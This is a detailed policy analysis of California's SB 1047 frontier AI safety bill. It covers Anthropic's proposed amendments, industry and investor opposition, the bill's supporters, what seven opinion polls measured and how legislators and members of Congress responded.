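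Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on 23 July. Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood but wanted to preserve its "safety core". It argued that companies building frontier models should have a safety plan, give the public an honest account of it, and have an incentive to make it work. Anthropic already had such a plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and had applied it to two major product launches. It considered the burden reasonable for a company that could spend $100 million training a model.

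Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before harm occurred. The state could have sued a developer whose plan fell short of the bill's standards, and the developer would have had to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough to write such rules. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. The company argued that a new agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong precautions.

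Anthropic proposed that the bill rely on deterrence. Each developer would decide what went into its safety plan. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the developer failed to write, publish or follow a plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor plan had contributed to the catastrophe would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

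Anthropic disagreed with Y Combinator and a16z on the question that mattered most to them, which was whether AI developers should be responsible for how others misuse their models. Courts do not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse such requests, and therefore has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

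Deterrence is weaker when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. A small developer could go bankrupt whether its model caused $5 billion of damage or $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Anthropic's proposal would also have left the state with few ways to correct a plan that was honest and published but inadequate.

In the letter, Anthropic also requested more than a dozen specific changes. It wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would have overseen developers, and to remove the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. It wanted 15 days to report a safety incident, narrower protection for whistleblowers and no mention of perjury. It also asked legislators to remove the catch-all category of critical harm and to replace the legal remedy of deleting a model's weights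 with a requirement to lock away a minimal number of copies. Anthropic committed to supporting the bill if it got all of these changes, but said it "may or may not" do so if it got only some.

### What changed on 15 August

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that Wiener said took Anthropic's concerns into account. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's*, he called the changes he had accepted "very reasonable".

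The most visible change was the removal of the Frontier Model Division. In the spring version analysed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the division was part of the state's technology department and would have reviewed developers' annual certificates. By June the bill had moved it to the Government Operations Agency, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed putting it under a Board of Frontier Models. The August amendments kept the board, gave some of the division's functions to the agency and sent developers' filings to the attorney general.

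| Subject | Before 15 August | Final text | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, board and attorney general | Abolish the division |
| Developers' certificates | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability | Remove perjury |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the developer's protocol | Make the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care |
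| Action before harm | Fines and injunctions | Injunctions; fines only for harm or an imminent threat | Only for missing, ignored or misrepresented plans, or imminent catastrophe |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, at a cost above $10 million | $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater |
| Checks on cluster customers | Required | Required | Remove |
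| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower rules | Include contractors | Include contractors | Developers' own employees only |

Wiener conceded more to the industry on fines than Anthropic had requested. Anthropic would have let the state penalise a developer that published no safety plan or lied about following one. Under the final text, a missing plan alone would not have led to a fine. Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said the change was meant to avoid concerns about premature enforcement. The change also weakened the part of the bill Anthropic most wanted to keep.

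The whistleblower rules survived almost unchanged. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had helped add them because people in the industry said non-disclosure agreements kept them from speaking out. The large companies were vocal about the rest of the bill but said little about this part, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). An exception was Anthropic, which worried that loosely worded protections would lead employees to leak trade secrets over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk.

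### Who changed position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter. Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but was "not certain of this". The first benefit it gave was that companies would have to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it. Some developers had no plan, others were vague about theirs, and no law specifically stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests.

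Amodei still had doubts about enforcement. The attorney general could seek an injunction under any part of the bill before harm occurred. Private auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including the duty of reasonable care, under rules set by the Government Operations Agency. Anthropic thought this probably would not bring back the detailed state supervision it had objected to in July, but the wording allowed it.

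Anthropic never explicitly supported the bill or asked Newsom to sign it, consistent with its July letter, which had promised support only if it got all the changes it requested. But it did tell Newsom, who was under pressure to veto the bill, that a leading developer could accept it and that the compliance burden was feasible. Amodei also criticised the bill's supporters. He thought SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because they had, until very late, underrated the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens.

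Other companies and investors did not follow Anthropic.

| | Before the August amendments | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would not support the bill as it stood | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs |
| OpenAI | In talks with Wiener's staff | Opposed the bill and called for federal law |
| Meta | Opposed the bill as hard to fix | Declined to discuss the amendments |
| a16z | Opposed | Opposed until the veto |
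| NVCA | Opposed, citing criminal liability among other reasons | Asked for a veto |

The National Venture Capital Association is the clearest example of an opponent that held its position after one of its objections had been met. The bill no longer included criminal liability when NVCA (2024) wrote to Newsom on 12 September, but the association still requested a veto. Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, was one of the most forceful opponents throughout. In December, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) described the campaign as a "winning crusade" and reported that Casado was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation.

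These opponents may have cared about the clauses even though they still sought a veto. By September the text was final, and a company that considered the bill improved but still harmful would have asked for a veto too. Welcoming the amendments in public would have weakened an opponent's case. The amendments also left some objections unresolved, since developers still faced audits, injunctions and possible damages.

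OpenAI's letter is better evidence of opposition to state law itself. Wiener could change the standard of care or abolish an agency, but no amendment could meet OpenAI's main demand, which was for federal law instead. Meta's position is harder to classify, because it objected to the bill's content but named no changes that would satisfy it. The investors were somewhere in between, since they listed many faults in the text but also believed more generally that government should not regulate the development of models at all.

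Anthropic's response shows that at least one large developer would accept a binding state law if legislators changed enough of it. But Anthropic was also the company most likely to accept one, because it had invested heavily in safety research, already followed a plan much like the one the bill required, and believed that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years. We can therefore infer little from its change of position about what would have persuaded a company without those beliefs.

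### The case for leaving regulation to Washington

OpenAI argued for federal regulation first because the national government employs most of the people who know a great deal about weapons. Officials need that knowledge to judge whether a developer has done enough to stop its model from helping to build a biological weapon. Kwon named the defence and intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the new U.S. AI Safety Institute. If each state set up its own office, the states would compete with these agencies for a small number of specialists. OpenAI also argued that developers would face a patchwork of state laws, and that decisions about open models would overlap with export controls and investment rules that no state can set. The federal government had signed several international agreements on AI safety as well.

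Anthropic agreed that the risks concerned national security and that, in theory, the federal government might handle them best. But it did not expect Congress to act in time. It also thought California could draw on federal expertise by using guidance from the AI Safety Institute, which was working with the companies.

The federal bills Kwon listed do little to strengthen OpenAI's case. He described one as giving congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another as widening access to research resources and a third as strengthening AI education. From his descriptions, none would have required OpenAI to write a safety plan or test a model. Its commitments to the White House were voluntary. A company could sincerely prefer federal law, but in August 2024 the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding law on these risks.

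Investors also objected on constitutional grounds. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states far more than its local benefits justify. In its letter, a16z called the burdens of SB 1047 tremendous and its benefits to California "essentially nil", because federal law already prohibited bioweapons and large cyberattacks. But those prohibitions punish attackers, while SB 1047 was meant to make developers take precautions before an attack. The firm relied on a 2023 Supreme Court case about pork, in which most of the justices preserved this balancing test but the Court still let California's law stand, and it is unclear how SB 1047 would have fared.

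### Vagueness, cost and the threat to leave

Opponents had good reason to call the standards vague. No settled method existed for testing whether a model could enable a catastrophe, so a developer could not know how much testing a court would consider sufficient. a16z argued that this uncertainty would discourage development until courts clarified the law, and that vague laws with criminal penalties might be unconstitutional. Changing the standard to "reasonable care" made it more familiar to developers, and removing the perjury provision removed much of the basis for the constitutional argument. But judges had no experience applying that standard to frontier models. Anthropic had difficulty interpreting its own policy, which suggests that honest companies would have disagreed about what the law required.

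The firm also argued that SB 1047 created new civil liability. Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence. a16z countered that this overstated existing law, because contracts between developers and users usually prevent claims for purely financial loss. That example does not fit the bill very well, since most victims of a cyberattack on a power grid would have signed no contract with the developer, and some might be injured or killed. Still, the audits and the power to impose fines based on training costs were new. thezvi judged that the bill's main addition to existing law was transparency.

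The argument about cost was strongest for companies just above the threshold. A large company can assign its existing lawyers to a new law, while a start-up has to hire outside counsel with money it would rather spend on computing. Anthropic, though much smaller than Google or Meta, thought it could manage the burden of the amended bill. The bill's opponents could fairly answer that Anthropic had already paid for most of the compliance work.

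Y Combinator predicted that companies would leave California because developers elsewhere would escape the bill's burden. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so moving to Texas would not exempt a company. He added that the same prediction about the state's privacy law had been wrong. In reply, a16z said the bill contained no such condition. It argued that the bill therefore exceeded California's powers, and that courts would limit its reach to California, so companies could avoid it by leaving.

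Only the second of these claims gives a company a reason to move. Wiener's comparison with the privacy law is not conclusive either. That law governs how companies treat Californians' data, while SB 1047 would have regulated the development of a model before anyone had used it, and a court might well have treated the two differently.

The economic evidence was mixed. According to a16z, San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and companies such as Tesla had moved their headquarters out of the state. But Bloomberg Law reported that Bay Area companies had received over $27 billion the year before, more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups. a16z also pointed out that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. This is evidence that large companies will keep a product out of a market,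 but not that they will relocate. Meta is based in California, so doing the same there would have meant withholding a model from its home state.

### Was the bill regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its largest companies turn regulation to their own advantage, for example by backing rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Critics suspected that SB 1047 was an example. Wiener himself said the bill required the largest developers to do safety testing they had already promised. Such a requirement would have cost them little and might have burdened newcomers. In its letter, a16z predicted the bill would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech".

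If the large companies had expected to benefit from the bill, they would probably have supported it or at least stayed quiet. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Transformer found no large technology company that publicly supported it. Associations representing such companies had opposed it from the start, when its thresholds and enforcement could still be changed. a16z's own letter also claimed that nearly every major AI developer and investor was concerned about the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was designed to benefit those developers.

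If any company sought an advantage from the bill, it was most likely Anthropic. The bill would have required Anthropic's rivals to adopt something like its own safety policy, and the company got many of the amendments it asked for. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were meant to "appease a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities or open-source developers.

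But most of Anthropic's requests would have eased the law for every developer, including its competitors. Its fine-tuning proposal would have particularly helped smaller firms. If a developer had spent $1 billion on a covered model, another company could have spent up to $100 million modifying it before taking on a developer's duties, compared with $10 million under the cost floor Wiener adopted. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would be unlikely to have asked for that. Anthropic did gain influence over the text, as lobbyists on many bills do, and used some of it to resist duties on itself, such as the 72-hour deadline.

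In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a later disclosure-based bill by Wiener, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description is hard to reconcile with Amodei's letter to Newsom, in which he had praised the amended SB 1047 for leaving the details of safety plans to the companies. Anthropic had evidently wanted a lighter law than the one it helped to shape.

A weaker version of the capture argument still holds. Compliance has fixed costs, so it burdens smaller developers more, even if no one intends this. For example, if audits, lawyers and record-keeping cost $3 million per model, they would add 3 per cent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.3 per cent to that of a $1 billion one. The disadvantage would have fallen on challengers training their first models above the threshold, since the bill placed no such duties on developers of cheaper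 models. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI was one such challenger.

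## The bill's supporters and what the polls measured

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly vote, and several of the bill's most famous supporters joined after him. The coalition had started with three sponsors, which in California are outside organisations that help write a bill and lobby for it. The legislator who introduces a bill is called its author.

The three sponsors had different aims. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation whose director, Dan Hendrycks, helped draft the bill and wanted to prevent catastrophes. Encode Justice began as a group of teenagers who wanted young people to have a say in AI policy. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI shared more widely. Astral Codex Ten credited the group's national affiliate with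 the idea of CalCompute. According to the blog, whose sources were anonymous supporters of the bill, somebody made a deal to combine the group's wish list with the safety provisions.

### Supporters who feared a catastrophe

The sponsors' statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists more than 70 academic researchers among the bill's supporters, including Hinton and Bengio. The Los Angeles Times editorial board endorsed the bill on 22 August, saying that expecting Congress to guard against catastrophic harm was wishful thinking.

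Musk had warned about the risks of AI for at least a decade. According to The American Prospect, he endorsed the bill a few days after discussing it with Hendrycks, who advised Musk's company xAI on safety. Musk had publicly insulted Wiener in July. Supporters valued Musk's endorsement because opponents had portrayed the bill as the work of Democrats hostile to progress, and few people would describe him that way.

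On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI sent Newsom a letter supporting the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, so their current employees who signed were publicly contradicting their employers. The letter is good evidence that some people with inside knowledge considered the bill reasonable, but it reveals little about how many of their colleagues agreed, because the signatories chose themselves and the companies employed many thousands of people. Some signatories also had a personal interest in the bill's whistleblower rules, which helped win the support of Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI employees who had criticised the company's approach to safety.

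### Supporters with other concerns

In September three organisations with little previous involvement in AI safety wrote to Newsom. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, had 160,000 members, and the National Organization for Women (NOW) had about 500,000. The third, Fund Her, raises money to elect progressive women in California. The Verge published their letters in *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) and asked why they had joined the campaign.

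SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Fund Her all mentioned catastrophic risks, but other concerns had led them to support the bill. SAG-AFTRA cited deepfake pornography and the theft of its members' likenesses. Christian Nunes, NOW's president, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Fund Her compared AI with social media, which it thought governments had regulated too late. After the veto, Nunes's *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* made the same comparison and accused Newsom of siding with the technology companies.

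SB 1047 would not have addressed most of these grievances. It did not regulate deepfakes or protect actors' voices, but other bills did. Newsom signed two of them, AB 2602 and AB 1836, at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles. According to the union, AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica, and AB 1836 extends protection to performers who have died.

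About a week later, on 24 September, more than 120 actors and producers asked him to sign SB 1047 as well. They did cite catastrophic risk, writing that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Joseph Gordon-Levitt sign letter* (2024). The Daily Dot reported that the actor Mark Ruffalo warned of terrorist attacks, lost jobs and deepfakes in one Instagram post.

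Dean Ball, a policy researcher sceptical of AI regulation, claimed that Encode Justice had recruited the actors and that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk. He thought they simply disliked AI and would support anything that hurt it. He may have been right about some of them, but he gave no numbers. The union's president, its chief negotiator and 12 members of its national board signed the letter, and The Verge concluded that their support had become more than "a marriage of convenience".

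Trade unions gave the coalition much of its size. The sponsors' list includes the Service Employees International Union, with nearly two million members nationally, the food workers' and ironworkers' unions, and the California Federation of Labor Unions. A few technology start-ups also joined, including Notion and Imbue. The length of the list overstates how many people were worried about AI catastrophes, but it shows that a frontier safety bill could attract groups with other complaints about the industry.

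The employees, the actors and the women's groups all wrote after the legislature had passed the bill, when only Newsom was left to persuade. By the time the actors wrote, he had already signed the two laws closest to the interests of SAG-AFTRA's members.

### Seven polls on one bill

Both sides also claimed to speak for the public. Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28 to 78 per cent across seven polls between May and September.

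| Dates in 2024 | Pollster and client | Sample | What respondents read | For–against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | Tests and safeguards against catastrophe; no opposing argument | 77 for |
| 9 July | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 California voters | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 59–20 |
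| 4–5 August | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 California voters | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 65–25 |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, for the California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | New agency, fines for start-ups, companies leaving; no supporting argument | 28–46 |
| Later in August | AI Policy Institute | California voters | Safety tests and liability; arguments from both sides | 70 for |
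| 11–13 September | YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same description as in May | 78 for |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Wording agreed between a supporter and a critic | 62–25 |

Nearly all the groups that commissioned the polls had a stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute is a think tank that uses polling to press politicians for stricter regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for AI safety laws, announced the think tank's July results in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) led with the 80 per cent who wanted Newsom to sign, and also cited a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75 per cent of the state's Latino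 voters supported the bill.

### What the wording did

Two comparisons separate the effect of the wording from everything else that differed between the polls.

The first is between the second AI Policy Institute poll and the Chamber's, which started four days after it ended. Both used online samples of about a thousand Californians, and legislators did not amend the bill in between. Support was 37 points lower in the Chamber's poll. The institute gave a margin of error of 4.9 points and the Chamber 3.1, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference much larger than this:

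√(4.9² + 3.1²) ≈ 5.8 points

The wording is by far the most plausible explanation for most of the gap between the two polls. Fei-Fei Li's article appeared between them, but one article in a business magazine could hardly have changed the minds of a third of the electorate. The samples also differed slightly, since the Chamber interviewed only likely voters, and the Chamber offered "neutral" as an answer where the institute had used "not sure" in July.

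In the second comparison, YouGov's clients reused almost all of the May description and added a sentence about the bill's possible national impact. YouGov interviewed Americans in every state, while David Binder Research had interviewed Californians four months earlier, yet support was 78 per cent in one poll and 77 in the other. Across both comparisons, answers varied much more with the wording than with the population surveyed.

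*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the full text of the Chamber's questions. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and rated how important it was for the state to lead the industry. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". The question ended with a warning that companies might leave, and it did not mention safety tests, catastrophes or the $100 million threshold.

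Parts of this description had some basis. The bill still included the Frontier Model Division when Rosenblatt's firm ran the poll, and the largest fines could have reached tens of millions of dollars. But the division would not have decided how companies built their models, and few start-ups would have spent enough on a single model for the bill's duties to apply. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. Wiener called it a push poll about "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

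A push poll, strictly speaking, is a canvassing operation disguised as a survey, and it contacts far more people than a sample requires. The Chamber's poll is better described as a test of its own message. It is still somewhat useful for showing roughly how voters react when they hear only from opponents, and even then fewer than half opposed the bill.

The May poll tested the message of the bill's supporters. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful systems for dangers such as "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons". Companies that found such a danger would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or face action by the attorney general. This description was closer to the bill than the Chamber's, but it omitted the new regulator, the cost and the objections of open-source developers. Support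 rose from 77 to 82 per cent after respondents read more about the main provisions, though they still had not been given the case against them.

### The wording both sides accepted

The most useful of the seven polls was a response to complaints about the earlier ones. Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's executive director, wrote the questions with Ball, who was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Their wording, published in the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, listed the bill's provisions for safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument about open-source AI and concentrated power, followed by the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sixty-two per cent of respondents supported the bill, including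 68 per cent of Democrats, 58 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans.

This wording left out the Chamber's main argument, that companies and jobs would leave California, but the July question included it. In the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), respondents read that opponents feared "needless" red tape, companies leaving the state and harm to small and open-source developers. They supported the bill by 59 to 20. Majorities therefore approved of SB 1047 after hearing either set of objections, provided they also heard what the bill was for.

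Among people who took a side, opinion barely moved during the fiercest part of the campaign. In the institute's three summer polls, 75 per cent of them were in favour in July, 72 per cent in early August and 71 per cent in the poll with Ball. Support among all respondents rose from 59 to 65 to 70 per cent, but the first increase is within the range that chance could produce. Opposition also rose between the first two polls, from 20 to 25 per cent, as fewer people answered "not sure".

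Opinion on who should regulate AI depended just as much on the question asked. In the Chamber's poll, 51 per cent preferred federal regulation and 25 per cent preferred state regulation. Colson and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, and 47 per cent wanted the state to lead while 34 per cent wanted only federal regulation.

### Approval and salience

A voter who approves of a bill after reading a paragraph about it may never have heard of it before and may forget it the next day. Whether a politician can safely ignore voters on an issue depends on its salience, meaning how much voters know or care about it.

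The July survey contains the best evidence of how strong support for the bill was. In it, 59 per cent of respondents supported the bill as described, but only 47 per cent then said their representatives should vote for it, and 38 per cent were not sure. Asked how a representative's support for the bill would affect their vote, 47 per cent said it would make no difference, 38 per cent said they would be more likely to vote for that representative, and 16 per cent said they would be more likely to vote against them.

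In the poll, that is a net gain of 22 points for a legislator who backed the bill. The gain in an election would have been much smaller, because respondents had just answered a dozen questions about SB 1047, while voters in November would be thinking about the presidency, prices and housing. Neither the July survey nor the Chamber's published questions included a question on whether people had heard of the bill. The Chamber found that 87 per cent had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but that covers any AI topic, from chatbots to share prices.

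In a May poll by David Binder Research, 86 per cent of voters said AI safety rules were an important priority for California, and 61 per cent called them very important. Respondents can call any number of issues very important when they don't have to rank them. The AI Policy Institute, which had an interest in emphasising public concern, conceded that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics" because its effects had so far been moderate.

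Weakly held opinions can also change once people learn who is on each side. Colson and Ball tested this by naming supporters, including Musk, Hinton and the Los Angeles Times, and opponents, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Only 48 per cent then sided with the supporters, against 33 per cent for the opponents. Among Democrats, 68 per cent had backed the bill in the first question, but just 50 per cent agreed with its supporters in this one. The two questions differed, so the names may account for only part of the drop. Still, the larger fall among Democrats is what one would expect if some of them followed Pelosi.

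### Did the support become pressure?

The Senate first passed the bill the day before David Binder Research finished its interviews in May, so these polls did not influence that vote. By late August, when all but one of the polls had shown large majorities in favour, the number of senators voting no had risen from one to nine.

The August amendments are a better test, because the AI Policy Institute had just asked voters about several of the disputed clauses. In its *Poll*, 69 per cent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17 per cent preferred liability only afterwards. Voters favoured keeping the Frontier Model Division by 56 to 16 per cent, and broad whistleblower protection by 69 to 17. Ten days after the poll closed, Wiener removed the division from the bill, along with most of the fines that the state could have imposed before harm occurred. He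 kept the whistleblower rules, which the large companies had hardly contested.

That pattern fits industry pressure much better than public opinion, but voters probably had weak preferences on such details. In July, a third of them had no view on whether the division should exist, and few people would probably have noticed its removal. Wiener lost little public support by conceding these points, and he hoped to gain some support from the industry.

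In September, according to the sponsors, more than 4,000 people called the governor's office to ask him to sign the bill and over 7,000 signed a petition. This was a real effort, but a small one compared with the size of the coalition. The number of callers was equal to about 2.5 per cent of SAG-AFTRA's membership alone. In her letter to Newsom, Nunes tried to give him an electoral reason to sign by reminding him how often women had voted for him.

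Politicians had the chance to learn the poll results. Politico's California newsletter reported the Chamber's result and the institute's very different one just before the final floor votes, and Fortune mentioned the YouGov figure on the day of the veto. Legislators could find a poll to support either position. Newsom knew, or could easily have known, that most voters approved of the bill when pollsters described it to them, but he had much less reason to think they would punish him for vetoing it.

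### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

More recent polls show large majorities for AI safety rules in general. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if these slowed development, and about nine in ten supported guardrails of some kind. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and a 2025 survey by Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI, in which 56 per cent trusted independent experts to develop the guardrails.

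Quinnipiac's result is the more informative of the two, because the university was not promoting a policy and its question mentioned a downside. But respondents were judging a principle rather than a specific bill, and support for SB 1047 looked weaker when pollsters gave details such as its author, its opponents and provisions people might dislike.

Voters also seem to have become less willing to leave AI regulation to Washington than the Chamber's poll implied, though the difference may come from newer questions that favour the states. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* covers a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Of 1,022 voters, 59 per cent opposed the ban and 73 per cent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Republicans opposed the ban by 50 per cent to 31. Common Sense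 Media campaigns for children's safety online, and some respondents may have been thinking of that rather than catastrophic risk.

A June 2026 poll asked directly about catastrophic risk. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, surveyed the California district of Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican whose bill to override state AI laws the group was fighting. It reported that 56 per cent of his constituents opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk, which is well below the national figure for safety standards.

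In Massachusetts, where legislators were considering similar rules, voters generally supported nine measures in a July 2026 poll. They included reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours, protecting employees who raise concerns, updating safety plans every year and fines of up to $1 million per violation. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) also reported that nearly 40 per cent of respondents used AI tools several times a week. Andrew Doris, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, thought that people felt powerless and wanted to act through their representatives. If he is right, the issue matters more to voters than it did in 2024, but their approval of the nine measures is weak evidence of that. Californians had approved of nearly everything on similar lists, even though half of them said the issue would not affect their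 vote.

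## How state legislators voted and what members of Congress said

SB 1047 won every vote in the Legislature, and almost no legislator voted against it until August. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, with seven senators not voting. In the final votes three months later, 16 Assembly members and nine senators voted against it. By then nine California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had publicly opposed the bill.

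### The votes before August

In the early votes, Democrats backed the bill and most Republicans did not vote. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records that all five Democrats on the Senate Appropriations Committee voted aye on 16 May and neither Republican voted. The Assembly privacy committee passed the bill 8 to 0 on 18 June, with only Democrats voting. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) lists the committee's three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, as absent. All three voted no on the Assembly floor ten weeks later. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9 to 1 on 2 July, with two members not voting.

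The Senate floor vote in May probably also followed party lines. Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats, and the totals are consistent with every Democrat voting aye, one Republican voting no and the other seven not voting.

Legislators spent little time on the bill in public. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists four minutes of discussion on the Senate floor in May, 55 minutes in the Assembly privacy committee and 42 in Judiciary. At the privacy hearing, each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each, and everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). In July, Ari Kagan, a co-founder of the AI toolmaker Momentum, told legislators the bill was necessary to prevent an AI disaster like Chernobyl or Three Mile Island (CalMatters, 2024).

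Committee members also had written analyses from their staff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of risks as serious as human extinction. The Democrats who voted aye in June therefore had access to both this warning and the staff's doubts about whether developers could guarantee the safety of modified models.

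### Members of Congress ask for a veto

On 15 August, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom asking him to veto it. The bill still had to pass the full Assembly. Lofgren and Khanna signed it, as did Anna Eshoo, Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa and Scott Peters. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the letter "admittedly unusual", since members of Congress seldom take sides on state bills.

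Lofgren and Khanna had already criticised the bill separately. Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reported that Lofgren told Wiener it could make California as unattractive to AI innovators as Europe, and that Khanna warned it would punish entrepreneurs. In the joint letter, the eight members argued that developers could not reasonably be expected to control everything users did with their products. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that they also said developers could not certify outcomes without intruding on users' privacy. The bill had never demanded complete control, but the privacy objection was fair for open-weight models, because a developer can supervise someone else's copy only by monitoring that person.

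Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made a fuller case on 19 August in a letter to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. They thanked Wiener for the August amendments but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill. They mainly argued that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem. They said the tests and standards the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped", so legislators had no evidence on which to base such a restrictive law.

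Anthropic had made a similar observation in July and concluded that the state should let developers write their own safety plans, while Lofgren and Eshoo concluded that the state should not legislate yet. To support their case, they cited a paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which they said debunked claims about "emergent capabilities" in large language models. The three researchers argued that apparently sudden jumps in ability often come from the way researchers score the tests. If so, dangerous abilities would be easier to predict, but that isn't evidence that they won't appear.

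The two members also argued that the government should prevent AI-assisted weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. This is a serious alternative for biological and chemical weapons, because instructions are of little use without materials and equipment. Such controls would do nothing about cyberattacks on infrastructure, which the bill also covered.

They predicted that the law would have little effect on open models because a developer could publish a model in another state and Californians could download it. Whether they were right depended on how far courts would have let California enforce the law against developers elsewhere.

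Lofgren and Eshoo worried that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms would influence the regulators. They wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to meet the same requirements. Most other opponents wanted small firms exempted, which the bill's $100 million threshold already did. The two members also thought the bill addressed speculative misuse and neglected harms that had already happened, such as scams and non-consensual pornography.

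They did support the bill's whistleblower protections, the public reporting that recent amendments had added, and CalCompute, although its funding was unclear.

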